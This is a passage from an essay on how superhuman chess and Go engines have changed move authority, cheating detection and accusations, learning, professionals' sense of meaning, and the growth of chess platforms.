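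Masters' opinions lost the most authority. In 1996, Go Seigen's criticism was enough to make professionals drop a move that had been winning games. Beheim explains this as prestige bias, the habit of copying successful people because they may know something others don't. This is reasonable when it is difficult to check for yourself. Today a professional could enter the position into KataGo and see its evaluation of the move in seconds. If the evaluation was favorable, Go Seigen's reputation would probably not be enough to make professionals stop playing the move. But unlike an engine, Go Seigen could explain his reasons.

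Some players gained from this. Kasparov wrote in 2010, seven years before AlphaZero, that players who train with computers are almost free of dogma, and that a move is "simply good if it works and bad if it doesn't". An unknown teenager can now show that a famous player is wrong. Engines also widened the choice of acceptable moves. In Anicker's example, chess teachers traditionally considered early pawn advances at the edge of the board slow and weakening, but AlphaZero and Leela often played them, and grandmasters soon did too.

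### Where engines don't have the last word

Humans keep some authority over the quality of moves even in chess, so Anicker overstates the change in writing that they have conceded all of it. An engine's evaluation is based on near-perfect replies, while a player needs the best move against a particular person. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that young grandmasters exploit this difference by choosing moves that are psychologically difficult to answer.

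Suppose an engine gives one move an expected score of 55 percent and another 50 percent. The second allows only one good reply, and if the opponent misses it, the expected score rises to 80 percent. If the opponent finds the reply 60 percent of the time, the second move is worth

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 percent

and is the better choice, assuming that the first move would be worth 55 percent against this opponent too. The engine supplies the 50 and the 80, but the player has to estimate the 60 from knowing the opponent. "Practically speaking" can therefore mean that the move is more likely to win, rather than being a polite way to excuse a mistake.

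Evaluations also differ between engines and between versions of the same engine. Regan found that Stockfish's evaluations were 50 to 60 percent higher than those of Rybka, an older engine, for the same positions. If a website defined a blunder as a loss of two pawns, a move that lost 1.4 pawns by Rybka's evaluation would pass, but by Stockfish's it would lose 2.1 or 2.2 and count as a blunder. Researchers can correct for this difference in scale by converting evaluations into expected scores, but they can't correct in advance for a wrong verdict, like the one on castling in Edwards's game. It is now usually a newer engine that overturns such a verdict, so players have little say in which moves count as good.

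For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases contain the result of perfect play, which makes them more like proof checkers in mathematics than like engines. In the 29th correspondence final, players could claim a result from the six-piece tablebase without playing the ending out. These claims counted only because the federation had adopted a rule allowing them.

Go provides the clearest case of humans seeing what a superhuman engine missed. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by surrounding a large group of its stones that formed a closed ring. KataGo treats such a group as safe and keeps predicting a win until it is too late to save the stones. A competent amateur can see the danger, so in these positions the amateur is the better judge. But people needed another program to find the weakness, and such rings seldom arise in ordinary games. Professionals therefore still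 have good reason to trust KataGo's evaluation of their openings.

Researchers later found the same weakness in other strong Go programs. They tried to remove it by training programs on positions that exposed it and by using a different type of neural network. The improved programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attacking programs could still beat them.

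## Secret machine help and the feeling of being in control

For most of the history of chess and Go, the strongest players could get useful advice during a game only from each other. Now a phone can find better moves than any of them. Playing those moves doesn't break the rules about how pieces and stones move, and correspondence and freestyle chess allow it. Other competitions need a separate rule that the moves must be the player's own. Chess already banned advice from other people, but now that anyone can secretly get superhuman advice, a brilliant game is no longer proof that the player found the moves.

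### Looking for an engine in the moves

Officials can compare a player's moves with an engine's. Strong players find many of the engine's moves unaided, so the useful figure is how far the match rate exceeds that of an honest player of the same strength in the same positions. A careful cheat can still escape detection, because a grandmaster may need help with only two critical moves in a 40-move game, which raises the match rate by at most 5 percentage points.

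A dispute in European Go shows how hard it is to interpret the rate at which a player's moves match an engine's. According to Pandanet (2018), the server that hosted an online team championship, a referee decided in March 2018 that a player had used the engine Leela. The referee forfeited the player's games that season and banned the player from the next. In the disputed game, 98 percent of the player's moves were among Leela's top three choices. In *Decision*, a forum thread about the ruling, Uberdude checked 50 moves by each side in two of the player's other games. The player matched Leela's top three choices 86 and 78 percent of the time, while the opponents, whom nobody had accused, matched them 80 and 74 percent of the time.

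How surprising 98 percent is depends on how obvious the moves were. If an honest player has an 80 percent chance of matching on each of 50 moves, the chance of at least 49 matches is

0.8^50 + 50 × 0.2 × 0.8^49 ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. If the chance is 90 percent a move, because more of the moves are obvious, the result is about one in 30. Both sums treat the moves as independent. In a real game, a player who reads one fight correctly may match the engine several times in a row, so extreme rates are more common than the sums suggest.

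Officials can also compare a performance with the player's record, but ratings lag behind players who are improving. Uberdude calculated that the accused player had performed 248 points above their rating that season. Uberdude and another British player had once exceeded their own ratings by about 300 and 214 points respectively, each over only a few games.

An appeals commission reversed the ban in May 2018. It accepted that the referee had acted in good faith and that the results looked suspicious, but found the analysis too weak to prove that the player had broken any rule. It also advised the European Go Federation to have players record themselves on camera. According to the federation's *Fair-Play Guide for online Go tournaments* (2025), video links first became compulsory in the 2023/24 season, in the championship's top league and the youth team event. Players must keep their faces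 in view and may not wear headphones. Pandanet now requires video of everyone in the championship, and if one player cheats, the team loses the match on all four boards.

A camera pointed at a player's face doesn't show what is on the screen, so a determined player could still cheat. Organisers have more control when players meet in person. EYGC 2026, a European youth Go event, bans phones, headphones and smartwatches from the playing hall.

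### A rare signal among many honest players

Even an accurate test can flag more honest players than cheats if cheating is rare. Suppose a website tests 20,000 players, of whom 100 cheat. The test detects 80 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags one honest player in 100. It will flag 80 cheats and 199 honest players, so 71 percent of the people it flags are innocent.

If the test wrongly flags only one honest player in 1,000, it flags about 20 of them alongside the 80 cheats. But a website that repeats the test every month gives each honest player twelve chances to be unlucky. If the monthly results are independent, the chance that the test flags an honest player at least once in a year is

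1 − 0.999^12 ≈ 0.012

or about 240 of the 19,900. There are still only 100 cheats to find.

Winning streaks raise the same problem. A player who wins 90 percent of games against weaker opponents will win 45 in a row about once in 115 attempts. Over 100 separate runs of 45 games, the chance of at least one perfect run is about 58 percent. Anyone who searches thousands of games for the longest streak and then calculates how unlikely it was will suspect many strong players who play often.

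Matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence is one way to limit the damage. After an online university championship, FIDE, the international chess federation, confirmed that a panel had counted one finalist's games as losses without relying solely on detection algorithms. FIDE then declined to seek a wider ban, which would have required stronger proof.

### Accusing players in public

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik began posting statistics about online players in 2023. FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes posts that named players, called Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday tournament "Cheating Tuesdays" and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. His evidence was mainly winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings.

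Experts consulted by FIDE's fair-play commission considered accuracy and performance ratings unreliable as proof of cheating. One of them, grandmaster David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's criteria to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks fitted normal statistical variation. Kenneth Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, two of the players Kramnik had singled out.

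Kramnik replied that publishing accurate statistics was not an accusation, and that he had turned to irony only because Chess.com ignored his requests to investigate. In July 2026 a panel of three found him guilty of bullying, unanimously, and of reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, by two votes to one. The majority decided that repeatedly linking named players with suspicious results can amount to accusing them, even without an explicit charge. They added that his analysis might have justified a private inquiry but not going public, especially since FIDE has a confidential reporting procedure.

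The chairman dissented on the accusation charge, arguing that statistics alone can't be an accusation and that other leading players had voiced similar suspicions. The panel banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. According to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), the Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled his appeal hearing for 4 December 2026.

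Public suspicion can do serious harm even if nobody proves anything. The grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused him panic attacks and a 68-point fall in his rating at faster games. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29, said he had become obsessed with proving his innocence. The fair-play commission mentioned his death but did not suggest that the accusations had caused it.

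An official body can make the same mistake. In October 2016, the Japan Shogi Association suspended the top-ranked player Hiroyuki Miura three days before a match for one of the game's main titles. Opponents had become suspicious partly because he left his seat more often than usual, but there was no hard evidence (The Japan Times, 2016). That December, an independent panel found no evidence of cheating. The association reinstated Miura and cut three executives' pay by about 30 percent for three months (The Japan Times, 2016), but he had already missed the title match. The association's head resigned in January (The Japan Times, 2017).

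Days before suspending Miura, the association had announced that it would ban smartphones and other electronic devices during official games, starting in December. Such bans also protect honest players, since leaving the board is much less suspicious when nobody has a phone.

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen withdrew from the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis after losing to 19-year-old Hans Niemann. He later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating online when he was younger but denied cheating at the board. The organisers delayed the live broadcast by 15 minutes, so that an accomplice following it could not send help in time, and searched players more thoroughly.

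FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. The chairman of Kramnik's panel cited the case to argue that suspicion can be reasonable even if a full inquiry finds no cheating. He thought that publishing statistics, like withdrawing without comment, did not amount to an accusation. But the majority ruled against Kramnik, which limits how far players can go in hinting that someone cheated.

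Penalties are much heavier when FIDE establishes cheating. ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* reports that a player lost his grandmaster title and received a three-year ban, with one year suspended. That investigation began with a phone in a toilet cubicle, a kind of physical evidence that the shogi and Go officials never had.

### Cheating without a prize

The Go teacher who criticised the 2023 study of professional play began teaching at an online school in 2020. The school's practice league had no ratings or prizes, so the staff did not expect cheating. But some students were soon playing better than their teachers, and in a few games both sides played the engine's top moves throughout. In a 2026 essay about engines and Go culture, the teacher estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten used it constantly.

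Some students later confessed, and the teacher interviewed many of the cheaters. Most described curiosity or laziness. They had started a normal game with an engine open on a second monitor, reached a difficult move and looked up the answer, as if peeking at the solution to a puzzle. Others wanted to seem competent, and some would play only moves that the engine estimated would lose no more than a certain number of points. All of them maintained that they were still in artistic control and thinking for themselves, and that the engine only helped them fulfil their potential.

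The teacher calls this evidence anecdotal. The figures are estimated from memory, and judging a game too good for a student is as prone to error as any other detection method. Students who confess may also differ from those who don't, and they may say they were curious because it is less embarrassing than admitting they wanted to win.

The effect of cameras gives some support to the students' explanation. The teacher found that video controls stopped almost all cheating in important online tournaments during the pandemic, although a determined cheat could easily have got round them. Having to plan a deception may put off someone who would otherwise look at an engine on impulse. But prestigious events also attract different players, who have more to lose if organisers catch them, so the cameras may be only part of the reason there was so little cheating.

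Rules alone had not had this effect. The teacher thinks the reversal of the 2018 ban led European organisers to expect that accusing anyone would cause them trouble and achieve nothing. The teacher says chess websites, by contrast, detect cheating automatically and are willing to punish it.

### Feeling in control and understanding the choice

The students may have been sincere when they said they felt in control. A person feels in control when they experience a decision as their own. Actual control here means understanding one's choices well enough to explain why a move works, recognise when it would fail and continue sensibly without the engine. One reader of the teacher's essay similarly distinguishes the sense of agency from "choices made with understanding".

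A player who follows every engine suggestion can still feel in control, because they click on each move and could stop at any time. But the engine determines the moves, and anyone else who followed it would play the same ones. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the teacher describes an old acquaintance who had reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how AI had improved his play. When the teacher looked through his games, they concluded that he was using an engine in every one.

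A player who rejects some suggestions is harder to judge. Suppose an engine gives three moves win rates of 55, 54.8 and 54.5 percent, and the player chooses the third because it suits their style. The choice may reflect real taste, but the player knows it is safe only because the engine has ruled out the bad moves. A player who rejects the first move because they couldn't handle the resulting fight understands more, since the win rate doesn't account for their limitations. Researchers could test whether a player's vetoes reflect understanding by hiding the win rates and mixing a few bad moves in with the engine's suggestions. If the player rejects good and bad moves equally often, the vetoes don't reflect understanding.

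Players make every move themselves if they consult the engine only after the game. They can still be wrong about what they have learned, because a good move often looks obvious once the engine has shown it, and recognising a move is a different skill from finding it. The teacher, who studies with engines, admits to constantly fighting the temptation to stop thinking while one is running. A player could guard against this by writing down a move and a reason before checking the engine, then trying a similar position without help some weeks later.

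### Whether people notice how little they have learned

Controlled experiments in education provide better evidence than recollections of a Go school. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the unaided group during practice, but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without AI. They did not think they had learned less. Students with the tutor did about as well in the exam as the unaided group, but believed they had done better.

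Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who had it write the code. However, they chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked more questions.

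People can also misjudge how well they perform while the AI is still helping. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four points.

These studies make the teacher's account more believable because they show that people can lose skill, or fail to gain it, without noticing. They don't confirm the estimates of how many students cheated, and none involved Go players. The results for the tutor and for programmers who asked questions suggest that the outcome depends on how people use the help. A player who only reads an engine's answers could learn almost nothing, but could learn from the same engine by trying to find each move first.

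### Copying and deceiving

Someone who consults an engine during play can get an answer for every move, and may never discover which moves they could not have found alone. Several readers of the essay object that players have always copied stronger players, usually without fully understanding the moves. They are right that players never invented all their own moves, but a player who copied a master's opening had to think alone once the game departed from it.

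Another reader thinks the essay puts too much weight on the harm cheats do to themselves. They argue that cheating is wrong mainly because it deceives the opponent, who wanted to play a person and could have played an engine at any time. The deception would be just as bad if the cheat understood every move. A student who passively clicks through an engine's analysis at home deceives no opponent, even if they learn nothing.

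## What players say their work now means

People play for different reasons, and a superior machine threatens some of those reasons much more than others. Players who feel cheated when an opponent secretly uses an engine evidently want something from the game that an engine can't supply. But some of the best players say engines have taken away their reason for playing.

### The argument that human play is pointless

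The pessimistic argument is short:

1. The point of playing chess or Go is to produce the best possible play.
2. Machines produce better play than people do.
3. An activity loses its point once something else achieves that point better.
4. Human chess and Go have therefore lost their point.

Go professionals have faced the question of what their work is for now that AI plays better than they do. Santa Fe Institute's *AI*, a talk abstract, describes masters who for 500 years devoted their lives to understanding strategy, each generation building on the last, and asks why anyone should continue if AI can show them the ultimate strategy. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, an article about a book by Lee Sedol, opens by asking what a professional's role is "in a game with a predetermined answer". Both exaggerate what engines have done, since nobody has solved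 Go, but that may not matter to a professional who can't improve on KataGo's moves.

Machines play chess better than people do, but producing the best possible play is not the only reason to play. In 1990, years before Deep Blue, millions of club players played even though they had no hope of playing a better game than Garry Kasparov, whose games they could read in any chess magazine.

An activity also doesn't necessarily lose its point when something else does it better. People still solve crosswords although the newspaper already has the answers. Surgery could plausibly lose its point, because patients want to recover and don't much care how, but a surgeon who could still improve on the machine's work would have a reason to operate.

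So the argument fails for most players. It comes closest to succeeding for the few professionals who were strong enough to advance the game and saw that as their job.

### Discovery, contest and self-expression

Professional players could find at least three kinds of meaning in their work. They could discover something about the game that nobody knew, test themselves against another person, or express their own character or taste through the way they played.

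A single game can provide discovery, self-expression and contest. Suppose a Go professional in 1995 spent months working out a new corner sequence, won a title with it and became known for it. The same player in 2026 could still win the title, and fans might still recognise the style. But KataGo would have evaluated the sequence in seconds, and if it was good, other professionals would probably have known it already. The machine would have taken away most of the discovery, some of the self-expression and very little of the contest.

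### Why contest survives

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), published almost twenty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, a player tries to achieve a goal, such as getting a golf ball into a hole, using only the means the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, like carrying the ball there by hand. The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

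A chess player could arrange the pieces into a checkmate in a few seconds, but players want to reach checkmate by legal moves against someone who is trying to prevent it. Asking an engine for the moves is another efficient means that they agree to give up. By this definition, stronger engines don't ruin a contest between two people, just as faster cars don't ruin a footrace.

Kasparov called the comparison with footraces "spurious" in 2010, because cars don't help anyone run faster, whereas chess computers affect how well people play. He was right that engines change the contest. Lee Sedol said in September 2026 that Go professionals used to rest or look over old games on the day before a match, but now practise against AI until shortly before it starts (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). But however they train, players still have to overcome each other.

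Players can also make a hopeless game against a machine competitive again by putting the machine at a disadvantage. Shin Jin-seo chose the two-stone handicap for his July 2026 match against KataGo. The day after the last game, he told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that the match had felt like a wall even with the handicap, though preparing for it had made him more confident. He did not think he had beaten AI, but he had become convinced that he could narrow the gap. He said that without a handicap, humans still struggle to hold out even when they play their best.

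Some competitors want to be the strongest Go player of any kind, which a human champion has not been since 2016. When Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that he would not be at the top even if he became number one through "frantic efforts", and that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). Suits's definition explains why two people would still want to play each other, but the human champion is still weaker than the machines. Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human player, responds differently. He says that he can't be arrogant with AI around and that it gives him "a reason to keep improving".

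### When the point was to discover

Suits's definition is less help to someone who played in order to discover. A climber who wants the climb can ignore a helicopter to the summit. But an explorer who wanted to be the first to map a valley loses that chance once a satellite has photographed it, even if they refuse to look at the photograph and map the valley themselves.

Suits saw this difficulty when he imagined a utopia where machines do all the work and science is complete. A person who loves research can still do it there by refusing to look up the answers, but research has become a game. Near the end of the book, its main character fears that people who came to see their lives as mere games would no longer think them worth living. Mathematicians have had more reason than most to take that fear seriously in 2026, because their work is largely discovery.

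In an interview with 연 (2026) on 31 August 2026 (*알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*), Lee called himself, with a laugh, the first person to lose a job to AI. He said he had expected to advance the technique of Go, or show it a new direction, and to inspire people by doing so. Once professionals had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer imagine showing anyone a direction, so being a professional lost its meaning for him.

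Lee had put it more sharply earlier that year to Michelle Kim, who wrote *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* for MIT Technology Review. He told her, "I learned Go as an art", and said that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art and that his reason for playing had "vanished". Matovic (2026), in *Article*, started a forum discussion of Kim's report on 27 February, and Griffin seems to reproduce the whole text.

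Over ten years, Lee Sedol has described his defeat by AlphaGo in different ways. In March 2016, after three losses and one win, he admitted that the defeats had hurt but said he had "enjoyed every moment of playing", so they "really didn't damage me greatly", as DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* reported. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing", a remark that The Decoder quotes. He may have come to see the defeat differently once superhuman programs became public and every professional began studying with them. He may also remember 2016 as worse than it felt at the time.

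AI may not have been Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* notes that he had hinted at it in March 2019, after losing a special match to the younger Chinese champion Ke Jie. On television in June 2020, he said fairly mildly that AlphaGo had "influenced" his decision, according to Kim's *Lee Sedol*. He was in his mid-thirties and losing to younger rivals, so he might have retired soon anyway.

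Lee has also told different audiences different parts of his view. In *8 years later*, published on Google's own website, Lee (2024) was "quite optimistic" about AI in daily life, provided that people set clear principles for it, and said that students can learn far more from AI games. That same year, he warned parents and students at an education fair in Seoul that the arrival of AI "may not be a happy ending". These statements are compatible, since AI could be good for students of Go and bad for the person who used to lead them.

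In Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, an interviewer asked Lee whether he would learn Go again if he were born again. Lee said that he could learn it and enjoy it, but that he was no longer sure he would turn professional. His answer distinguishes enjoying the game from wanting to make it his life's work.

### Whether engines have ended discovery

Engines produce good moves without explanations, so human players can still look for the reasons behind them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. The computer scientist Nicholas Tomlin, who has studied what AlphaGo Zero learned, thinks players have picked up "probably only a small portion" of what they could.

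A professional who worked out such a principle and explained it to others would have discovered something. That might not satisfy Lee, who wanted to find a new direction for the game rather than explain one a machine had already found. Researchers have also begun to extract ideas from engines automatically, as they did for the four chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans, so people may soon not be the only ones doing this work.

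In his book, which Go Magic quotes, Shin Jin-seo writes that true study with AI means imagining moves beyond its recommendations and "aiming for an answer beyond the answer". Such moves must exist because engines are imperfect, and the correspondence champion Jon Edwards once found a winning rook move that the chess engines of the day had missed. Researchers could measure how often Go professionals manage this now by collecting the moves they played that an engine rejected at the time, then checking which ones a much stronger later version prefers. They would also need to count the rejected moves that turned out to be bad, because a player who disagrees with an engine often enough will sometimes be right by luck.

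By September 2026 Lee sounded more hopeful. At a conference in Seoul, he said that professionals had studied AI for so many years that they understood it much better and had begun to play a human kind of Go again. He also claimed that a player who understood even three out of ten AI moves could rank among the best. The figures aren't literal, but his claim implies that most professionals still copy moves they don't understand, and that understanding, rather than memory, now separates the best players from the rest. Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between earth and sky, and said he would need a handicap to play him.

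### Playing in one's own way

Players can express themselves without being the best. A pianist can have a personal way of playing a sonata that thousands of people play better. Engines threaten self-expression in Go indirectly, because professionals also want to win. If everyone else has learned the engine's openings, a player who prefers an unusual one may be less likely to win with it.

*The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) describes how Ke Jie opened a match against AlphaGo in May 2017 by placing his fourth stone on the 3-3 point, deep in a corner. Viewers in the commentary room gasped, because players normally saved the move for later in the game and only AlphaGo was known for playing it so early. AlphaGo had done so regularly that January while winning 60 online games against leading professionals, some of whom at first thought it had lost its mind. By 2021, Ke Jie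 was complaining to a Chinese news outlet that seeing the same openings again and again was "very tiring and painful to watch".

He may have been consistent. Playing AlphaGo's own move against it in 2017 was a bold and personal choice, but the same choice no longer distinguishes a player when every professional makes it.

But players may be giving up more self-expression than winning requires. In the Korean games that researchers measured, even the eventual winner lost a total of about 260 percentage points of win rate over the first 150 moves. An unfashionable opening move that loses one or two points matters little by comparison, and it also takes the opponent out of prepared lines. Professionals who all play the same openings may be doing so to avoid risk or save preparation time.

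Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, learned the game from her father, also a professional. She told Michelle Kim that she had needed time to "abandon everything I had learned before" because her intuition had turned out to be wrong. She learns from KataGo by developing a new gut feeling rather than by reasoning through each move. If her taste in moves now comes largely from a machine, it's hard to say how much of her play expresses her own character. That was also hard to say when she got her taste from her father, although he could tell her what he liked about a move.

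Engines have also helped her as a competitor. The best male players seemed invincible to her until she analysed their games with AI and saw how often they made mistakes. Shin Jin-seo finds meaning in using his games to tell a story that no machine could. Part of that story comes from the contest, since spectators enjoy the mistakes and comebacks of two people under pressure. The rest depends on whether players still make recognisable choices, which nobody has measured well.

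### Chess champions

Chess champions who have spoken about engines sound less wounded than Lee. Kasparov was angry enough in 1997 to suggest that Deep Blue had secret human help, but by 2010 he could joke about the defeat. He wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a "$10 million alarm clock" had not made him feel any better. He thought machine superiority in chess had always been "just a matter of time". According to The Decoder, he has since said that AI has not hurt chess and that people remain interested in human players. In 2019, Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero.

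Chess players had decades to get used to the idea that machines could surpass them. Go professionals went from being the highest authorities on the game to learning from a machine in hardly any time. According to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, almost every Go player expected Lee to beat AlphaGo in 2016, except its developers and Fan Hui, the European champion it had already defeated.

A player's age may matter as much as the game they play. Carlsen grew up with engines, so he never had a role as an authority to lose. Francisco Toro, who argued in Persuasion in 2023 that engines had been good for chess, pointed out that nine of the world's top ten players had been born after 1987. He wrote that many older players had watched "in horror" as machines made their expertise redundant. If age does matter, complaints about lost meaning should fade as players who remember the earlier game retire, even if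 engines keep restricting what a player can discover. Younger players may never have expected to discover much. However, Kasparov doesn't fit this pattern, and evidence from a few champions can't show whether it holds for other players.

### Whether chess is still fun

Toro's main claim was that AI had "turbocharged" human mastery, which people had feared it would displace. That is too strong for the years since Deep Blue, because Bilalić and colleagues found only a small rise in the accuracy of the top twenty players over that period.

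Sam Kahn, an editor at Persuasion, replied that chess had indeed reached a higher level, but that "the fun has gone out of it". He is the club player who missed the arguments that used to follow a game. He also dislikes the security that players now need to keep engines out of competitions. He writes that most people play to enjoy themselves and use their intelligence, and that he hopes only to surprise himself by playing a little better than last time. Whether a machine has made chess "objectively better" doesn't matter to someone with those aims.

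Kahn and Toro could both be right, since players can improve while enjoying the game less. But if the pleasure lies in the process, as Kahn believes, it is harder to see how an engine could spoil it. Two players can still leave their phones in their pockets and argue about their game. One reader compares chess to fishing, which fish-finding sonar hasn't ruined for people who mainly want to be on the water, and advises Kahn to look for chess players with the same attitude.

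Kahn depends on other people more than this advice suggests. A post-game argument needs several people who don't know the answer, and any one of them can end it by checking an engine. His opponent in the sandwich queue did nothing wrong by entering their moves into one, and Kahn might well have looked too. If most players want the engine's evaluation, the few who would rather argue will struggle to find others to argue with. They have lost something, even though nobody forced them to use an engine.

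Kahn also thinks chess players took their defeat fairly well because chess is about intelligence, while people value art for expressing someone's own truth. Lee's testimony doesn't fit that distinction, because he learned Go as an art and mourns it as an art.

Neither essay offers much evidence about enjoyment. Kahn relies on his memories and one recent tournament, and Toro writes about strength. The number of people who play chess can't settle the question either, because new players may enjoy different things from the ones Kahn misses.

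### Players whom reporters rarely quote

Most of the published testimony comes from a few champions, and reporters return to Lee Sedol because he is exceptional. He won 50 titles before he retired, and Lee Hajin, a former professional, says in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024) that "everyone looked up to him". Lee Sedol could realistically hope to change how people played Go. Most professionals never could, so they may have lost less when AI took over the discovery of new ways to play. But they may have lost more in other ways if their income and self-respect depended on being the strongest player their students could ask.

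The broadest source is *The future came first*, a 2025 Korean book by the journalist and novelist Jang Kang-myoung. According to Margins, he interviewed 30 current and former Go professionals and six other experts on the game. They had regarded Go as art and philosophy, and took pride in being its highest authorities. After AlphaGo, they had to discard theories they had known all their lives and learn again from AI. Jang concludes that AI can destroy experts' authority and pride even if their jobs survive. An editor's note on the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page for the book adds that some players benefited, but that in general AI either overwhelmed professionals or forced them to coexist with it.

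Jang's thirty interviews, some with people who have left, are much better evidence than quotations from three or four stars, but we can't infer from them what proportion of professionals feel this way. Jang wrote the book partly as a warning about what AI may do to novelists like himself, and players with a strong sense of loss may have been more willing to talk to him. No comparable interview study or survey of chess professionals seems to exist.

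A survey of only current professionals would understate how many had stopped finding their work meaningful. Suppose 40 out of 100 professionals stop finding their work meaningful and 30 of those 40 quit. Only 10 of the remaining 70, or 14 percent, would report this loss of meaning, although 40 percent of the original group had experienced it. The survey would also miss talented teenagers who decided not to become professionals.

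Go associations know who held professional status in 2015, so researchers could try to contact all of those players, including those who have since left. They could ask separately how much each player had cared about discovering new moves, beating opponents and playing in their own style, and what had happened to each of these since. Players may misremember their motives from before AlphaGo, as Lee's changing account suggests, so the researchers should compare the answers with interviews the same players gave before 2016.

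## Careers, audiences and access

Lee Sedol lost his reason for playing once machines could beat him, but a community can still grow after machines surpass its best members. Growth here means that more people play, watch or earn money from the game, or that they earn more from it.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo became the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, but he needed a two-stone handicap, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). In November, *26세 신진서, 바둑 통산 상금 1위 등극...누적 110억5000만원 돌파* (이데일리, 2026) reported that his career prize money had nonetheless reached 11.05 billion won (about $7.9 million at 1,400 won to the dollar), the most any Korean Go player has won.

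### How much chess has grown

Chess.com, the largest chess website, had one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to its *Chess Stats*. By the end of March 2026 it had more than 252 million, according to the company's quarterly *Board Report* (2026). That total includes everyone who ever opened an account, and one person can open several, so daily use is a better measure. An average of 9.7 million people used the site each day in the first quarter of 2026, about 4 percent of the membership and 17.7 percent more than a year earlier. Users played 2.6 billion games that quarter.

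*How AI Transformed Chess* puts the number of players worldwide at 605 million. That figure has circulated since a 2012 poll, so it can't show recent growth.

Most people seem to visit Chess.com to play rather than to follow the professionals. Viewers watched 3.9 million hours of its broadcasts in the quarter, or about 16 seconds a day for each daily user. Many fans watch on players' own channels instead, but readership of the site's chess news also fell by 61.8 percent in a year, while the number of games rose by 14.5 percent.

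Anicker writes that prize funds have grown too. There are more well-paid events, but the biggest match pays less than it used to. Kasparov and Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and the 2024 world championship match had a fund of $2.5 million, little more than a third as much after inflation. Some of the newer money comes from outside traditional chess. The winner of the chess event at the 2025 Esports World Cup, for example, received $250,000.

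Players seldom publish what they earn from streaming, but for a few it apparently exceeds their prize money. Anicker quotes one elite player at the 2024 Candidates tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, who said during the event that he "would not play" if he couldn't make recap videos for his audience. Few other grandmasters have an audience as large as his.

Grandmasters are also getting younger, and in 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion at 18. Anicker thinks engines helped the young by making older players' experience less valuable. The record for the youngest grandmaster suggests that this happened early. It fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002, but only to 12 years and 4 months by 2021. Nearly all of the fall came before self-taught engines existed, while databases, the internet and older engines were spreading. However,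 the record reflects only the most exceptional children, and ambitious parents now enter children for far more tournaments.

### Watching a game without understanding it

A classical chess game can last five to seven hours, and for much of that time nothing visible happens. According to Anicker, most fans used to read the moves in a magazine weeks later, with a master's notes, and had to be fairly strong players to enjoy them.

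The evaluation bar lets beginners follow a chess game without judging the position themselves. When the bar swings, they know at once that the last move was a mistake, often before the grandmaster who played it does, and they can watch to see whether the opponent notices.

Websites have since changed the game to suit this audience. Shorter time limits cause more mistakes, so the bar swings more often. Some events show the players' heart rates or provide a "confessional booth" where a player can tell viewers about the game during play.

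### Platforms against the federation

Chess.com pairs millions of amateurs for games, organises tournaments for the elite, and employs commentators to cover them. This makes it a rival to FIDE, which had long run the most important events. According to Anicker, some Chess.com tournaments have prize funds comparable to those of FIDE's biggest events. Chess.com also launched its own world championship, then renamed it a "global championship" under pressure from FIDE. Magnus Carlsen, who has close ties to Chess.com, chose not to defend his world title after FIDE refused his demands for more games and faster time limits.

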